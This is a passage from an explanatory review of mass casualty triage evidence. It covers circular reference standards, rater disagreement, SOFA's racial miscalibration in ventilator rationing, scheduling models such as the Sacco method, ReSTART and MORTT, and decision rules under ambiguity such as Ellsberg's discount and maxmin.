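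*Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (2023), by the same group, reviewed 15 studies of full-scale exercises with actors, all at risk of bias. In seven, each study's own researchers had written the correct answers, and three did not report where the answers came from. Six had possible conflicts of interest, mostly because an author had helped develop the triage scheme. Actors cannot fake a failing pulse, so the organizers supplied the vital signs, which saved responders the time and effort of measuring them.

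A more basic limit of exercises is that they can't show who is savable. An invented patient has no later course, so a "correct" expectant tag only means that the responder agreed with whoever wrote the case. The mock attack that Park and colleagues used to test the new British tools didn't test expectant tagging at all, because neither tool has an expectant category. It did show that responders were faster with Ten Second Triage than with MITT, with no visible loss of accuracy (80.3% against 79.3%).

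The most recent reviews have not changed this picture. Suda and colleagues found 25 eligible studies on managing mass casualty incidents and could make evidence-based recommendations only about training. They judged that no triage scheme was superior in every respect and that randomized trials of triage were almost impossible. Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, also found no scheme superior, but they relied on just four earlier reviews, including one about emergency nurses and one about portable ultrasound. Their claim that AI tools improve triage is based on two of those four, neither of which tested whether a tool could recognize people beyond saving.

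*Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, a study of everyday ambulance triage in England published in 2026, raises a further doubt about the registry evidence. It warns that earlier estimates of triage tools' accuracy were often biased because registries contain an unrepresentative mix of patients. Everyday triage differs from disaster triage, but researchers in both fields depend on such registries.

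### Reference standards that assume the answer

A triage system's measured accuracy can change drastically when only the reference standard changes. Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, applied SALT to 3,097 adult trauma patients in Milwaukee and compared the resulting categories with two standards. SALT's sensitivity for the delayed category was 1.3% under a standard based on consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure, but 72.2% under one based largely on the care patients went on to need. The first standard classed 7.5% of the patients as delayed, and the second classed 83.8% that way.

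The second standard came from the emergency researcher E. Brooke Lerner, who had led the work on SALT, and several colleagues. They argued that nobody could compare triage schemes without agreed definitions of the categories. In *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems* (2014), they describe how 13 experts refined a set of criteria over three rounds of voting. All but one of the criteria reached over 90% agreement in the last round, and the experts settled the remaining one by email.

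Agreement makes studies comparable, but voting cannot settle which patients belong in the expectant category. That depends on the resources at hand, and hospital records do not show what would have happened with fewer resources. Researchers therefore often use whether the patient died as a substitute, because the records do contain that.

Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, applied START and SALT to the charts of 100 trauma patients at an Ohio hospital. They classed patients in the single category "dead/expectant/black" if they died within 48 hours or left the hospital with extremely severe brain damage. Six patients met that definition. Each scheme tagged three patients black, all of them among the six.

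By this measure, neither scheme set aside anyone who was savable. But the reasoning is circular, because the standard counts anyone who died as someone who could not have been saved. If a patient bleeds to death because the surgeon arrives late, that patient belongs in the black category under the standard, and a scheme that would have withheld surgery counts as correct. The standard can also err in the opposite direction, because a patient tagged black who survives after three operations and weeks in intensive care counts as wrongly tagged, even for a disaster where no such care exists.

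The sample also included only three people tagged black, so the confidence interval for the 100% success rate begins at 29%. The data are therefore compatible with a rule under which most people tagged black would live.

A larger study of children shows that a label can look convincing when researchers assign it afterwards. Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *Paediatric major incident triage*, used Lerner's criteria to sort 4,962 injured children from England and Wales. The criteria placed 29 of them in the expectant category, and all 29 had died. Yet 27 had gone to intensive care, so hospital staff had evidently thought treatment worth trying. If the criteria identify expectant patients partly by their deaths, the 100% death rate is true by definition. Even if they do not, the researchers sorted the children using information from their hospital stay, which a rescuer at the scene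 would not have had.

Malik and colleagues were testing whether triage tools could recognize children who needed immediate treatment, so they did not check whether any tool would have identified those 29. They also left out SALT and ASAV because both require judgments that are hard to recover from records. They had to exclude two-thirds of the children in the registry because measurements from before they reached the hospital were missing. Of the excluded children, 3.1% died, compared with 1.1% of those included, so the study underrepresents the children most likely to die.

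### Whether raters agree

If two trained people disagree about whether someone is likely to survive, at least one of them is wrong, even if there is no reference standard to check them against. *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020) compares the judgments of three trained raters who used SALT to sort 247 real patients under the age of 14 from their records. They sorted every child three times, imagining an incident with 10 victims, then 100, then 1,000.

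The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between pairs of raters, kappa was 0.37 to 0.59 for 10 victims, 0.13 to 0.36 for 100, and 0.05 to 0.36 for 1,000. In the largest incident, some pairs barely agreed more often than chance. These figures cover all the categories together, so they do not show how much of the disagreement was about survival.

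The researchers had expected that as the number of victims grew, raters would class more children as expectant, because under SALT they judge survival "given current resources". The share classed as expectant stayed about the same, and raters instead adjusted to the larger incidents by classing more children as minimal.

The raters may have judged survival from the injury alone and ignored the available resources. Or the number of victims may have given them too little information, because 100 casualties beside a large hospital may get better care than 10 on a remote road. Or perhaps few of the children had injuries whose outcome depended on resources. Three raters reading charts from one hospital cannot settle which explanation is right. But if rescuers behave the same way, the expectant category will work more like a fixed rule than its designers intended. Rescuers would then set aside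 too many people after a small incident, or keep too many in the queue for treatment after a very large one.

Triage skill also fades. Suda and colleagues cite a study of emergency workers trained in ASAV, the Bavarian scheme that leaves the black category to doctors. The workers sorted 84% of cases correctly at first and 77% when retested at least a year later, although far fewer of them took the second test. In a follow-up by the same researchers, accuracy rose to 86% after retraining.

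### Judging survivability after the event

One way to avoid this circularity is to ask experts whether each death was avoidable. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people and physically injured 237 others at the Manchester Arena in England in May 2017, a public inquiry asked a panel of specialists in blast injury, surgery, intensive care and radiology whether earlier or different treatment could have saved any of the dead. *Recommendations for victim survivability assessment methodology* (Ballard, Bull and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's method.

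The panel sorted injuries into three grades. Injuries were "unsurvivable" if survival was impossible even with the most advanced treatment starting immediately. They were "unlikely to be survivable" if the panel would not have expected survival under those conditions but could not rule it out. They were "potentially survivable" if they could kill but other people were known to have survived them. The experts examined autopsy reports, scans of the bodies, witness statements and video, and used the pools of blood visible in the footage to estimate how fast people had bled.

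They concluded that 21 people had unsurvivable injuries and that one person had potentially survivable ones, because a tourniquet could have controlled the bleeding from their leg wounds. They first graded the injuries of two of the 21 as unlikely to be survivable, because credible witnesses described movement or attempts at treatment after the explosion. They changed those grades after police and security video showed that one victim could not have moved as described, and that the other was struggling to breathe in a way that pointed to severe lung damage as well as blood loss.

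One family and its medical experts disputed one of the 21 unsurvivable grades. The panel responded with new analyses, including a reading by a second radiologist who had not seen the first reading, and a comparison with soldiers who had similar injuries. The inquiry accepted the unsurvivable grade for 20 people.

Specialists with scans and video revised their judgment about two of the 22 victims, and other specialists challenged one of their conclusions. A rescuer in a dark, crowded foyer has a few seconds and none of that evidence. But both revisions made the prognosis worse, so they do not support the idea that more evidence always uncovers people who could have been saved.

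The panel also judged survivability assuming perfect care from the first moment, which a triage officer can't do, so someone with potentially survivable injuries might still be classed as expectant when help is scarce. Ballard and colleagues write that a lack of detailed information about survivors hindered their work, because people who lived through similar injuries would have been the best evidence of survivability. Because the panel assessed only people who had died, nobody can calculate a triage error rate from its grades.

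### Scores for rationing ventilators

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and hospitals had crisis plans for rationing ventilators and intensive care beds. Many of those plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to determine which patients to set aside. SOFA adds up points for failing organs, so a higher total suggests a greater risk of death. Its designers did not intend it to predict whether an individual would die.

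Under many of the plans, a SOFA score of 6 or more suggested a low chance of survival. Among the hospitalized patients in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, only 33% of those with such scores died, so two-thirds lived with treatment. Age alone predicted death better than SOFA did, both in the whole group and among the 642 patients in intensive care. SOFA did better than age in a separate group of intensive care patients without COVID-19, so the researchers warned against applying an established score to a new disease.

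A score also needs to be well calibrated, so that about 40% of patients with a predicted 40% risk of death do die. A score can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated for some of them. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. The score therefore overestimated Black patients' risk, and crisis plans based on it would have given them lower priority than their chances of survival warranted.

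Suppose a plan denies ventilators to everyone whose score implies a 50% risk of death or more. If Black patients at the cutoff actually have a 40% risk, they go without ventilators while White patients with an actual risk of 48% receive them. The plan applies the same cutoff to everyone, but the result is unfair because the score overestimates Black patients' risk.

The pattern appears in more than one study and with more than one score. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, a 2026 paper, cites research on 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other severity scores consistently predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in Connecticut, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a score of 6 or more. This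 alone does not prove bias, since some patients may have arrived sicker. Combined with poor calibration, though, it means more Black patients would have reached the cutoff, and the score would have understated many of those patients' chances of survival.

### The added chance of survival

These studies record what happened to patients who had care, but not what would have happened without it, so none of them measures how much treatment adds to a person's chance of survival. Suppose 100 people meet the criteria for a black tag and 10 survive with full care. Treatment raised their average chance of survival by 10 percentage points if all 100 would have died without it, but by only 6 points if 4 would have lived anyway.

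People who have truly stopped breathing have almost no chance of surviving without help. The 10% survival rate in Cross and Cicero's registry may therefore be close to the amount by which full hospital care raises their chance of survival. Field care after an earthquake would raise it less, but the registry cannot show how much less.

The difference between a patient's risk of death and how much treatment would help matters more for SOFA. Suppose a ventilator would raise one patient's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.6 and another's from 0.8 to 0.95. A cutoff based on the risk of death would exclude the first patient and include the second, although the ventilator would add 0.5 to the first patient's chance and only 0.15 to the second's. Testing how accurately SOFA predicts death would not reveal this mistake, because the predictions for both patients could be correct.

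A randomized trial could measure how much treatment raises casualties' chances of survival, but during a disaster it would mean deliberately withholding treatment from some of them. The Danish reviewers of live exercises considered randomized trials of triage unfeasible for ethical and practical reasons. Estimates for people classed as beyond saving therefore have to come from models, expert judgment or comparisons between patients who happened to receive different care.

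## Does putting the most savable first save more lives?

In computer models, treating the most savable first usually saves more lives when help is scarce, and the gain grows with the shortage. But "most savable" has to mean the people whose chance of survival rises most, per minute of a team's time, if they are treated now rather than later. A team that starts with whoever has the best chance of survival can save fewer people than one that follows START.

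Nobody has measured whether putting the most savable first saves more lives in real disasters, because randomized trials are impractical and responders often leave poor records. Mills's 2012 dissertation, *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, cites a study of the Oklahoma City bombing that found almost no documentation of how responders made their triage decisions.

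Researchers use models to compare the orders in which patients could be treated. For each kind of patient, they assume a chance of survival, how quickly waiting lowers it, and how long treatment takes. They then calculate how many people would survive under each order. The calculations are sound, but they rest on uncertain assumptions.

### A priority index from scheduling theory

Suppose one surgeon has two patients. Each minute of waiting lowers the first patient's chance of survival by c₁ and the second's by c₂, and their operations take s₁ and s₂ minutes. If the surgeon starts with the first patient, the second waits s₁ minutes, which costs c₂s₁ of an expected life. The opposite order costs c₁s₂. The first patient should therefore go first if c₁s₂ is greater than c₂s₁, which is the same as

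c₁/s₁ > c₂/s₂.

Each patient's priority is the rate at which waiting lowers their chance of survival, divided by the time their treatment takes. Scheduling theorists call this the c-mu rule, because they write μ (mu) for 1/s, the number of treatments a team can complete per minute. In *Patient Triage and Prioritization under Austere Conditions*, Sun, Argon and Ziya trace the rule to a 1956 paper. The rule also works for longer queues, because swapping two neighbors changes nobody else's wait. If a patient with a lower priority is directly ahead of one with a higher priority, swapping them increases the expected number of lives saved.

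Suppose a patient with a chest wound has a 0.6 chance of survival, falling by 0.01 a minute, and needs a 60-minute operation. A patient with a leg wound has a 0.9 chance, falling by 0.004 a minute, and needs a 20-minute operation. The chest patient deteriorates faster, but the index is higher for the leg (0.004/20 = 0.00020) than for the chest (0.01/60 = 0.00017). Operating on the leg first gives 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.30 expected survivors, while operating on the chest first gives 0.6 + 0.66 = 1.26.

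If the chest patient's chance of survival fell by 0.015 a minute instead, it would be better to treat that patient first. Starting with the chest patient would still give 1.26 expected survivors, while starting with the leg patient would give only 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.20.

The index does not include the patients' starting chances, 0.6 and 0.9, so someone with poor odds can come first if those odds are falling fast and the treatment is short. But the rule assumes that chances fall at a steady rate, which cannot continue once a chance reaches zero. It also assumes that the surgeon eventually treats everyone. If there is time for only some patients, those left out lose everything that treatment would have added, so the surgeon should compare the added chance of survival per minute of treatment.

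Real patients do not decline steadily. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) uses trauma experts' estimates of how survival changes with delay for several kinds of injury, and the resulting curves are not straight lines. Its method helps decide whom to transport by calculating how much delay is expected to reduce each patient's chance of survival. The method can handle an uncertain diagnosis because it weights each possible injury by its probability. A 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull therefore adds a tenth of the reduction that delay would cause if the bleeding were certain.

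### The Sacco method

The Sacco Triage Method applies this reasoning to a whole disaster. Its developers conceived it shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) describes a version for soldiers.

A rescuer first scores each casualty from 0 to 12, with up to four points each for breathing, pulse and movement. A casualty who takes 10 to 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse of 61 to 120 and obeys commands scores 12, while one with no breathing, pulse or movement scores 0.

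The score then gives a chance of survival through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. For gunshot wounds assessed at the scene, Navin and colleagues fitted the curve to 4,156 Pennsylvania trauma records and obtained

P = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w = −4.70 + 0.70 × score.

The score predicts death fairly well, as the registry studies in the previous section found, but hospital records cannot show how fast people get worse without treatment. Navin and colleagues therefore asked 11 trauma doctors, nurses and paramedics to estimate how each score would change every half hour for six hours. The experts gave their estimates anonymously, saw each other's reasons and then estimated again, and the researchers took the median. For three of the scores, the two steps together give these chances of survival:

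| First score | Treated now | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

If an ambulance can take one of three people with these scores now, another in 30 minutes and the last in 60, taking the person with the best chance first (8, then 7, then 4) gives 0.96 expected survivors, ignoring travel time. In Navin and colleagues' simulations, scores of 2 to 4 count as immediate under START and scores of 6 to 8 as delayed, so START would take the person with a score of 4 first and would give at most 1.07. The best order is 7, 4, 8, which gives 1.29, because the person with a score of 8 can safely wait an hour, unlike the person with a score of 7.

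If the ambulance could make only two trips, the best plan would be to take the person with a score of 7 and then the one with a score of 8, for 1.25 expected survivors. The person with a score of 4 would stay behind, although their injury would be the same.

With dozens of casualties there are too many possible orders to compare by hand, so the Sacco method uses a linear program, a standard way of finding the best plan within fixed limits. Let V(s,t) be the number of people with first score s whom ambulances take in period t, and P(s,t) their chance of survival if taken then. The program chooses the values of V that maximize

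Σ P(s,t) × V(s,t),

the expected number of survivors. The number of people taken in any period cannot exceed the places available, and the number taken with any score cannot exceed the number of people who have it. A computer solves this in seconds and can solve it again whenever conditions change. Newer models extend the same idea. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025), a review, describes one that chooses the next patient and the hospital together, using current information about the hospitals.

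Maximizing survivors is only one possible goal of triage. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (2025) describes military software with that goal, but also mentions reverse triage, which ranks people by how soon they can return to duty. Even where everyone agrees on counting survivors, some would object that the result is unfair to people with a poor chance of survival.

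Navin and colleagues compared their method with START in 18 simulated incidents of 60 casualties each, and their method produced more expected survivors in every one. In one group of incidents, half the casualties were immediate and half delayed. When ambulances could take 20 people every half hour, the method gave 17.0 expected survivors and START at most 12.2. When they could take only six, the method gave 11.2 and START at most 4.3. START does not specify an order among immediate patients, so its upper limits assume the order that gives the most expected survivors.

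These results are weaker evidence than they look. The simulation used the same survival and deterioration estimates to choose the plan and to count the survivors, so the linear program could not do worse than START. The comparison shows how many fewer people START would save if the estimates were right. Navin and colleagues also worked for ThinkSharp, the company that sells the method, and Mills found no systematic tests by anyone else.

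Mills also describes practical objections. After a bridge collapse, reviewers concluded that the method would not have helped, because nobody would have entered patient data before the ambulances left. The program can also produce orders that rescuers find hard to follow. In one published example, it ranked patients by score in the order 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3. Navin and colleagues offer printed rules for medics without a computer, which came close to the best plan in their simulations, but these too change every half hour.

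### When delayed patients should go first

Mills, Nilay Argon and Serhan Ziya looked for a rule that rescuers could apply while keeping START's categories. They used a fluid model, which treats the patients as a liquid draining from the scene at a constant rate instead of as separate people, so they could solve for the best order with ordinary calculus.

The model's first result resembles the c-mu rule. If one group's chance of survival falls faster than the other's throughout the response, that group should go first, even if its chance is always lower. In practice, neither group's chance is likely to fall faster the whole time. Immediate patients get worse quickly at first, and then their chance levels off near zero. Delayed patients hold steady for a while and then decline steeply. At a time Mills calls t_m, the delayed patients' chance starts falling faster than the immediate patients'.

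Mills proved that under these conditions the ambulances should move all the delayed patients in one unbroken block, and that the block should include t_m. The best time to start is when the gap between the two groups' chances is the same at the beginning of the block as at the end. As the gap is roughly symmetrical around t_m, Mills simplified this to a block with t_m in the middle. If there are D delayed patients and K ambulances, and a round trip takes θ minutes, the block lasts Dθ/K minutes and should start at

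t_m − ½ × Dθ/K.

This is the core of ReSTART, short for Resource-based START. Ambulances take immediate patients until that time, then all the delayed patients, then any immediate patients who remain. If the formula gives a negative number, delayed patients go first from the beginning. In one of Mills's scenarios t_m is 35 minutes. With 20 immediate patients, 20 delayed patients and round trips of 30 minutes, the rule works out as follows:

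| Ambulances | Time to move all delayed patients | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 minutes | Delayed, then immediate |
| 10 | 60 minutes | Immediate for 5 minutes, then delayed, then the remaining immediate |
| 30 | 20 minutes | Immediate, then delayed, as in START |

A simpler version chooses one order at the start and keeps to it. It follows START if the total number of immediate and delayed patients is at most 2Kt_m/θ, and otherwise puts delayed patients first. Rescuers can choose the order as soon as they have counted these patients, before they know who belongs in which category.

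Mills tested both versions on simulated incidents with 50 patients, random travel times and 5, 10 or 15 ambulances. The average reduction in critical mortality (the share of immediate and delayed patients who die) compared with START ranged from zero, when injuries were mild and ambulances plentiful, to 6.8%, when injuries were moderately severe and there were only five ambulances. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*, the journal article on the model, also reports that the new rule outperformed START in the scenarios considered.

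*ReSTART* (Mills, Argon and colleagues, 2014), a later version for clinicians, covers 9,000 simulations. Average critical mortality was 8.5 to 9.3% lower than under START, depending on the mix of injuries, but results for individual incidents ranged from 2.2% worse to 21.2% better. When injuries were evenly spread from mild to severe, the average gain was 16% with three ambulances and 2.9% with 14.

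### A nuclear explosion in a city

A computer model called MORTT (model of time and resource-based triage) tests the American nuclear planners' advice to put moderate injuries ahead of severe ones when resources are short. Each surgical team in the model picks a patient from the highest-priority group, operates, and then picks the next. While the teams operate, some of the waiting patients die, at a rate that depends on their injury. Patients may also die after surgery.

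MORTT's developers imagined a 10-kiloton bomb exploding at ground level in a large American city. They used blast models to estimate how many people would be in damaged buildings, and earthquake data to estimate their injuries, which they sorted into 68 types. They took treatment times and death rates from American military planning files. The model starts 70 minutes after the explosion and covers 48 hours. It leaves non-fatal injuries until last.

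The developers then compared orders of treatment. At the predicted number of victims per surgical team, teams saved about 10% more lives by treating moderate life-threatening injuries first, then severe, then mild, than by starting with the severe. With ten times as many victims per team, the moderate-first order saved more than three times as many lives as starting with the severe. Starting with mild life-threatening injuries did comparatively badly as the number of victims per team grew, because those people could have waited.

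The order of treatment matters more when there are more victims. Suppose an operation on a severe injury takes three hours and adds 0.3 to the patient's chance of survival, while one on a moderate injury takes 90 minutes and adds 0.5. An hour of surgery then saves 0.1 expected lives among the severely injured and 0.33 among the moderately injured. With few victims, the teams can treat both groups and the order makes only a modest difference, but with many, they never get past the first group, so the choice of group largely determines how many lives surgery saves.

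Treating patients in no particular order also did fairly well in MORTT. More than two-thirds of the life-threatening injuries were moderate, so a team choosing at random usually picked a patient with a moderate injury. Much of the benefit therefore came from not treating the most severely injured first, which takes less skill than predicting who will survive.

The developers varied the inputs they trusted least. They raised the death rates by 5, 10 and 20% and then doubled them, and moderate-first saved the most lives each time. With doubled death rates, its advantage at the predicted load grew from 10% to 40%. Its advantage at ten times that load changed only slightly when they started the model anywhere from 30 to 240 minutes after the explosion. Changing the priority of children or older people made little difference because they were a small share of the victims. The developers advised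 against any preference by age.

In MORTT, 1.4 times as many lives were saved when people with an injury and a radiation dose above 0.7 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) waited behind unexposed people with the same injury. A threshold of 3 gray saved even more, because lower doses have less effect on survival. Rescuers would have trouble applying either threshold, since in the first hours they may have to guess the dose from signs such as nausea and vomiting.

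The developers acknowledge several limits to the model. It counts only time spent operating and leaves no time for surgeons to wash, eat or sleep. It assumes that patients can travel elsewhere for further care, which is doubtful after a nuclear explosion. Its rates of death before surgery came from soldiers whom medics had already helped, so they are probably too low for civilians waiting without care. The developers checked that the model calculated correctly, but testing its predictions would require good records from a large disaster. They intended it for advance planning, not for doctors to use after an explosion.

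In MORTT, moderate-first saved more lives than severe-first, yet left fewer people needing intensive care beds on the first day, about 15,000 compared with 17,000. Both figures are far above the 9,000 beds available nationally without emergency measures.

### When sorting is worth the time it takes

All these rules assume that someone has already sorted the patients. Sun and colleagues studied the case of a single medic who has to both sort and treat them, for example after an attack in a remote place. Every patient is in critical condition, but the medic does not know who is immediate and who is delayed. The medic can treat a patient at once or first take time to assess how urgent their injuries are, while everyone else waits.

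With one patient, sorting only wastes time, because there is no order to change. Each additional patient is another person whom sorting might move ahead of a less urgent case. If sorting is quick enough, this benefit eventually outweighs the delay, so the medic should sort only when enough patients are waiting. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the threshold is four unsorted patients. If sorting takes too long, the medic should never sort, however many patients are waiting.

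Sorting everyone before treating anyone is a mistake in this model. When the medic finds an immediate patient, the medic should treat that patient right away, because nobody else can be more urgent. Delayed patients should wait while the medic keeps sorting. As they accumulate and fewer unsorted people remain, the medic should at some point stop sorting, treat the unsorted people in any order, and then treat the known delayed patients.

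The proof assumes that patients' chances of survival fall at a steady rate and that nobody dies while waiting. Sun and colleagues therefore tested the rule in a simulation without those assumptions. They simulated 5 to 25 patients, who each took 30 seconds to sort and 4 to 8 minutes to stabilize. An emergency physician with army experience estimated these times, because no studies existed. A rule that kept adjusting to the number of patients left usually came within about 6% of the lowest possible mortality. Sorting everyone was sometimes much worse. With 25 patients, 10% of them classed as immediate, and four minutes per treatment, it led to mortality up to 23% above the minimum, while not sorting came within 0.4% of the minimum.

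The advice to sort when there are many patients therefore has a limit. If treating everyone will take several hours, immediate and delayed patients decline at similar average rates over that period, so knowing the category helps less. With 25 patients and eight minutes for each, the adjusting rule stopped sorting altogether, as it did in a smaller incident when help arrived more than an hour late. Sun and colleagues still recommend a quick first look to separate out people with minor injuries and people with no chance of survival.

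### How far the results survive wrong inputs

Moderate errors do little damage to ReSTART. When Mills changed each number describing the survival curves at random by up to 10%, without adjusting the rule to match, ReSTART did significantly worse than START in only 2 of 7,500 simulated incidents. With changes of up to 20%, it did so in 82. The simpler version did worse more often, in 203 and 281 incidents respectively, because a small error can reverse its whole order of priority. Sorting mistakes also had a small effect in the scenario where ReSTART had reduced critical mortality by 6.8%. It still reduced it by 6.0% when rescuers wrongly classed 60% of delayed patients as immediate and corrected this after 40 minutes.

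Sun and colleagues' rule was similarly robust, staying close to the best possible result in nearly all scenarios when the true share of immediate patients differed from the expected share by up to 30%.

A larger error could matter much more, and nobody knows how large the errors are. In the example with three gunshot casualties, the best plan started with the person who scored 7, because the experts expected that person to get worse quickly. If they were wrong and that person could hold steady for an hour, the best order would be 4, 7, 8, which is what START recommends. That order would give 1.38 expected survivors, compared with 1.29 for the plan based on the experts' estimates.

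The models also share some inputs. Mills took survival curves from the Sacco method's estimates, as did Sun and colleagues, so if the method's 11 experts misjudged how fast people get worse, all three models are wrong in the same direction. Mills also relied on one emergency physician's estimates to convert the scores into START categories. MORTT is more independent because its death rates come from military files. Under MORTT, too, the most severely injured should not always go first.

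*Treatment Planning for Victims with Heterogeneous Time Sensitivities in Mass Casualty Incidents* adds some evidence from a real disaster, using the recorded times of operations at a field hospital after a large earthquake. In its model, patients who wait may need longer operations. Here too, less critical patients should sometimes go first, depending on how they deteriorate and how much operating time there is. By the model's estimate, its schedule would have finished the operations sooner and let fewer patients deteriorate than the hospital's plan did, but the schedule was not actually used there.

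AI systems trained on such models have the same gap. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) describes software that directs drones carrying medical supplies. In its simulation, each patient's chance of survival follows a randomly drawn curve. The software has no access to this curve, so it relies on the patient's current triage level and the time remaining. This is a reasonable way to train software to handle uncertainty about individual patients, but it cannot show whether the assumed curves resemble those of real people.

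None of these results supports a fixed category of people beyond saving. ReSTART gives expectant patients the lowest priority from the start, and Sun and colleagues leave them out of their calculations, so neither model tests whether setting them aside saves lives. The Sacco program and MORTT include many people with poor chances and rank them with everyone else. MORTT's best order puts severely injured people second, ahead of people with mild life-threatening injuries who can wait. A rule that permanently set the severely injured aside would lose some of the people this order saves when a surgical team becomes free in time.

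## Is doubt about an estimate a reason to discount it further?

Doubt is a good reason to correct an estimate. After that, there is little reason to lower it further if the errors are independent from patient to patient, but much more reason if one mistake could affect many patients at once. Decision theorists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a further penalty is rational, and their rules rank casualties A and B from the collapsed building differently.

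The best estimate of A's added chance of survival is 0.5, with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, while B's is a well-established 0.4. Ordinary expected value therefore puts A first. A team that wants to put B first by applying a confidence discount needs a rule for how much the doubt about A should count.

### Choices that no probabilities can explain

Most people who considered Ellsberg's two urns preferred to bet on the one with 50 red and 50 black balls over the one with an unknown mix, whichever color would win. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

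*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* also describes a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When a winning bet pays $100, people often prefer to bet on red rather than black. Yet they also prefer to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls would win. The second pair of bets adds yellow as a winning color to each bet in the first pair.

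This pattern violates the "sure-thing principle" of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The principle holds that if two options have the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in the second pair win on yellow, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, kept their original choices after considering the conflict with the principle.

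Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits these choices. It gives each option the score

p × (best estimate) + (1 − p) × (worst reasonable estimate),

where p, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the best estimate. This is the crude discount from the first section, and it puts B first once p falls below 0.75. If more evidence confirmed the best estimate for A, p would rise and A's score would approach 0.5.

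Ellsberg expected the objection that discounting a doubtful estimate further counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg replied that people who know their best estimate rests on little evidence may sensibly give up some expected benefit for protection in case the estimate is wrong. They might rely on the estimate when betting pennies but still want that protection when the stakes are high. Ellsberg did not try to prove that such people choose well, but admitted to being one of them.

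### Three formal rules

The strictest rule judges each option by its worst plausible expected result. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, write the value of an option f as

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C.

Here u measures how good each outcome is, E_P is the average of u under the probabilities P, and C is the set of probabilities that the decision maker takes seriously. If u is 1 when treatment saves a life and 0 when it doesn't, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.4, so the team treats B.

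Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if following this rule. Two of the conditions distinguish it from ordinary expected value. First, a mix of two equally good options must never be worse than either, because their uncertainties may offset each other. Second, mixing each of two options with the same sure result must not change which is better. The proof does not show that rescuers should accept these conditions, or which probabilities belong in C.

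Maxmin, as theorists call this rule, ignores everything above the worst case. If the range for A ran from 0.39 to 1, the team would still choose B. (Minimax regret, a different rule, limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one available.) A gentler version puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best. A then scores

0.1w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.8w,

which falls below B's 0.4 once w exceeds 0.625. At w = 0.5, A scores 0.5, the same as its best estimate. A team can therefore lean towards the worst case, with a weight of 0.6 for instance, and still choose A.

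The same figure, 62.5%, appeared in the first section as a probability. That probability was a belief about A's injury, which an examination could correct, whereas the weight w measures how much the team dislikes ambiguity. A team could think the two extremes equally likely and still set w at 0.7, and no fact about A's injury would show that choice to be wrong.

Maxmin does not keep belief and attitude apart in this way. If one team uses a wider range than another, it may know less about the injury or may simply be more cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separate the two with the formula

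V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The inner average is the option's expected result if the probabilities π are correct. The function φ (phi) turns that result into a score, and the outer average weights each score by μ (mu), which is how likely the decision maker thinks each π is to be correct. If the graph of φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same ranking as expected value. If the graph flattens as it rises, a bad possibility lowers the total by more than an equally large good one raises it.

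Suppose A's true gain is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and φ is the square root. A's total is (√0.1 + √0.9)/2, which equals √0.4, so A and B tie. With a logarithm, which flattens faster, A is worth as much as a sure gain of 0.3, so B goes first. Maxmin is the extreme case, with unlimited aversion to ambiguity. The smooth model would suit a health service that wanted doctors to supply μ, the medical judgment, and officials to choose φ as policy.

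Someone still has to supply μ, which is hard when evidence is limited. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth model a newer foundation and studies the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption is demanding here because how much treatment improves a patient's chance of survival can't be learned from records of treated patients alone.

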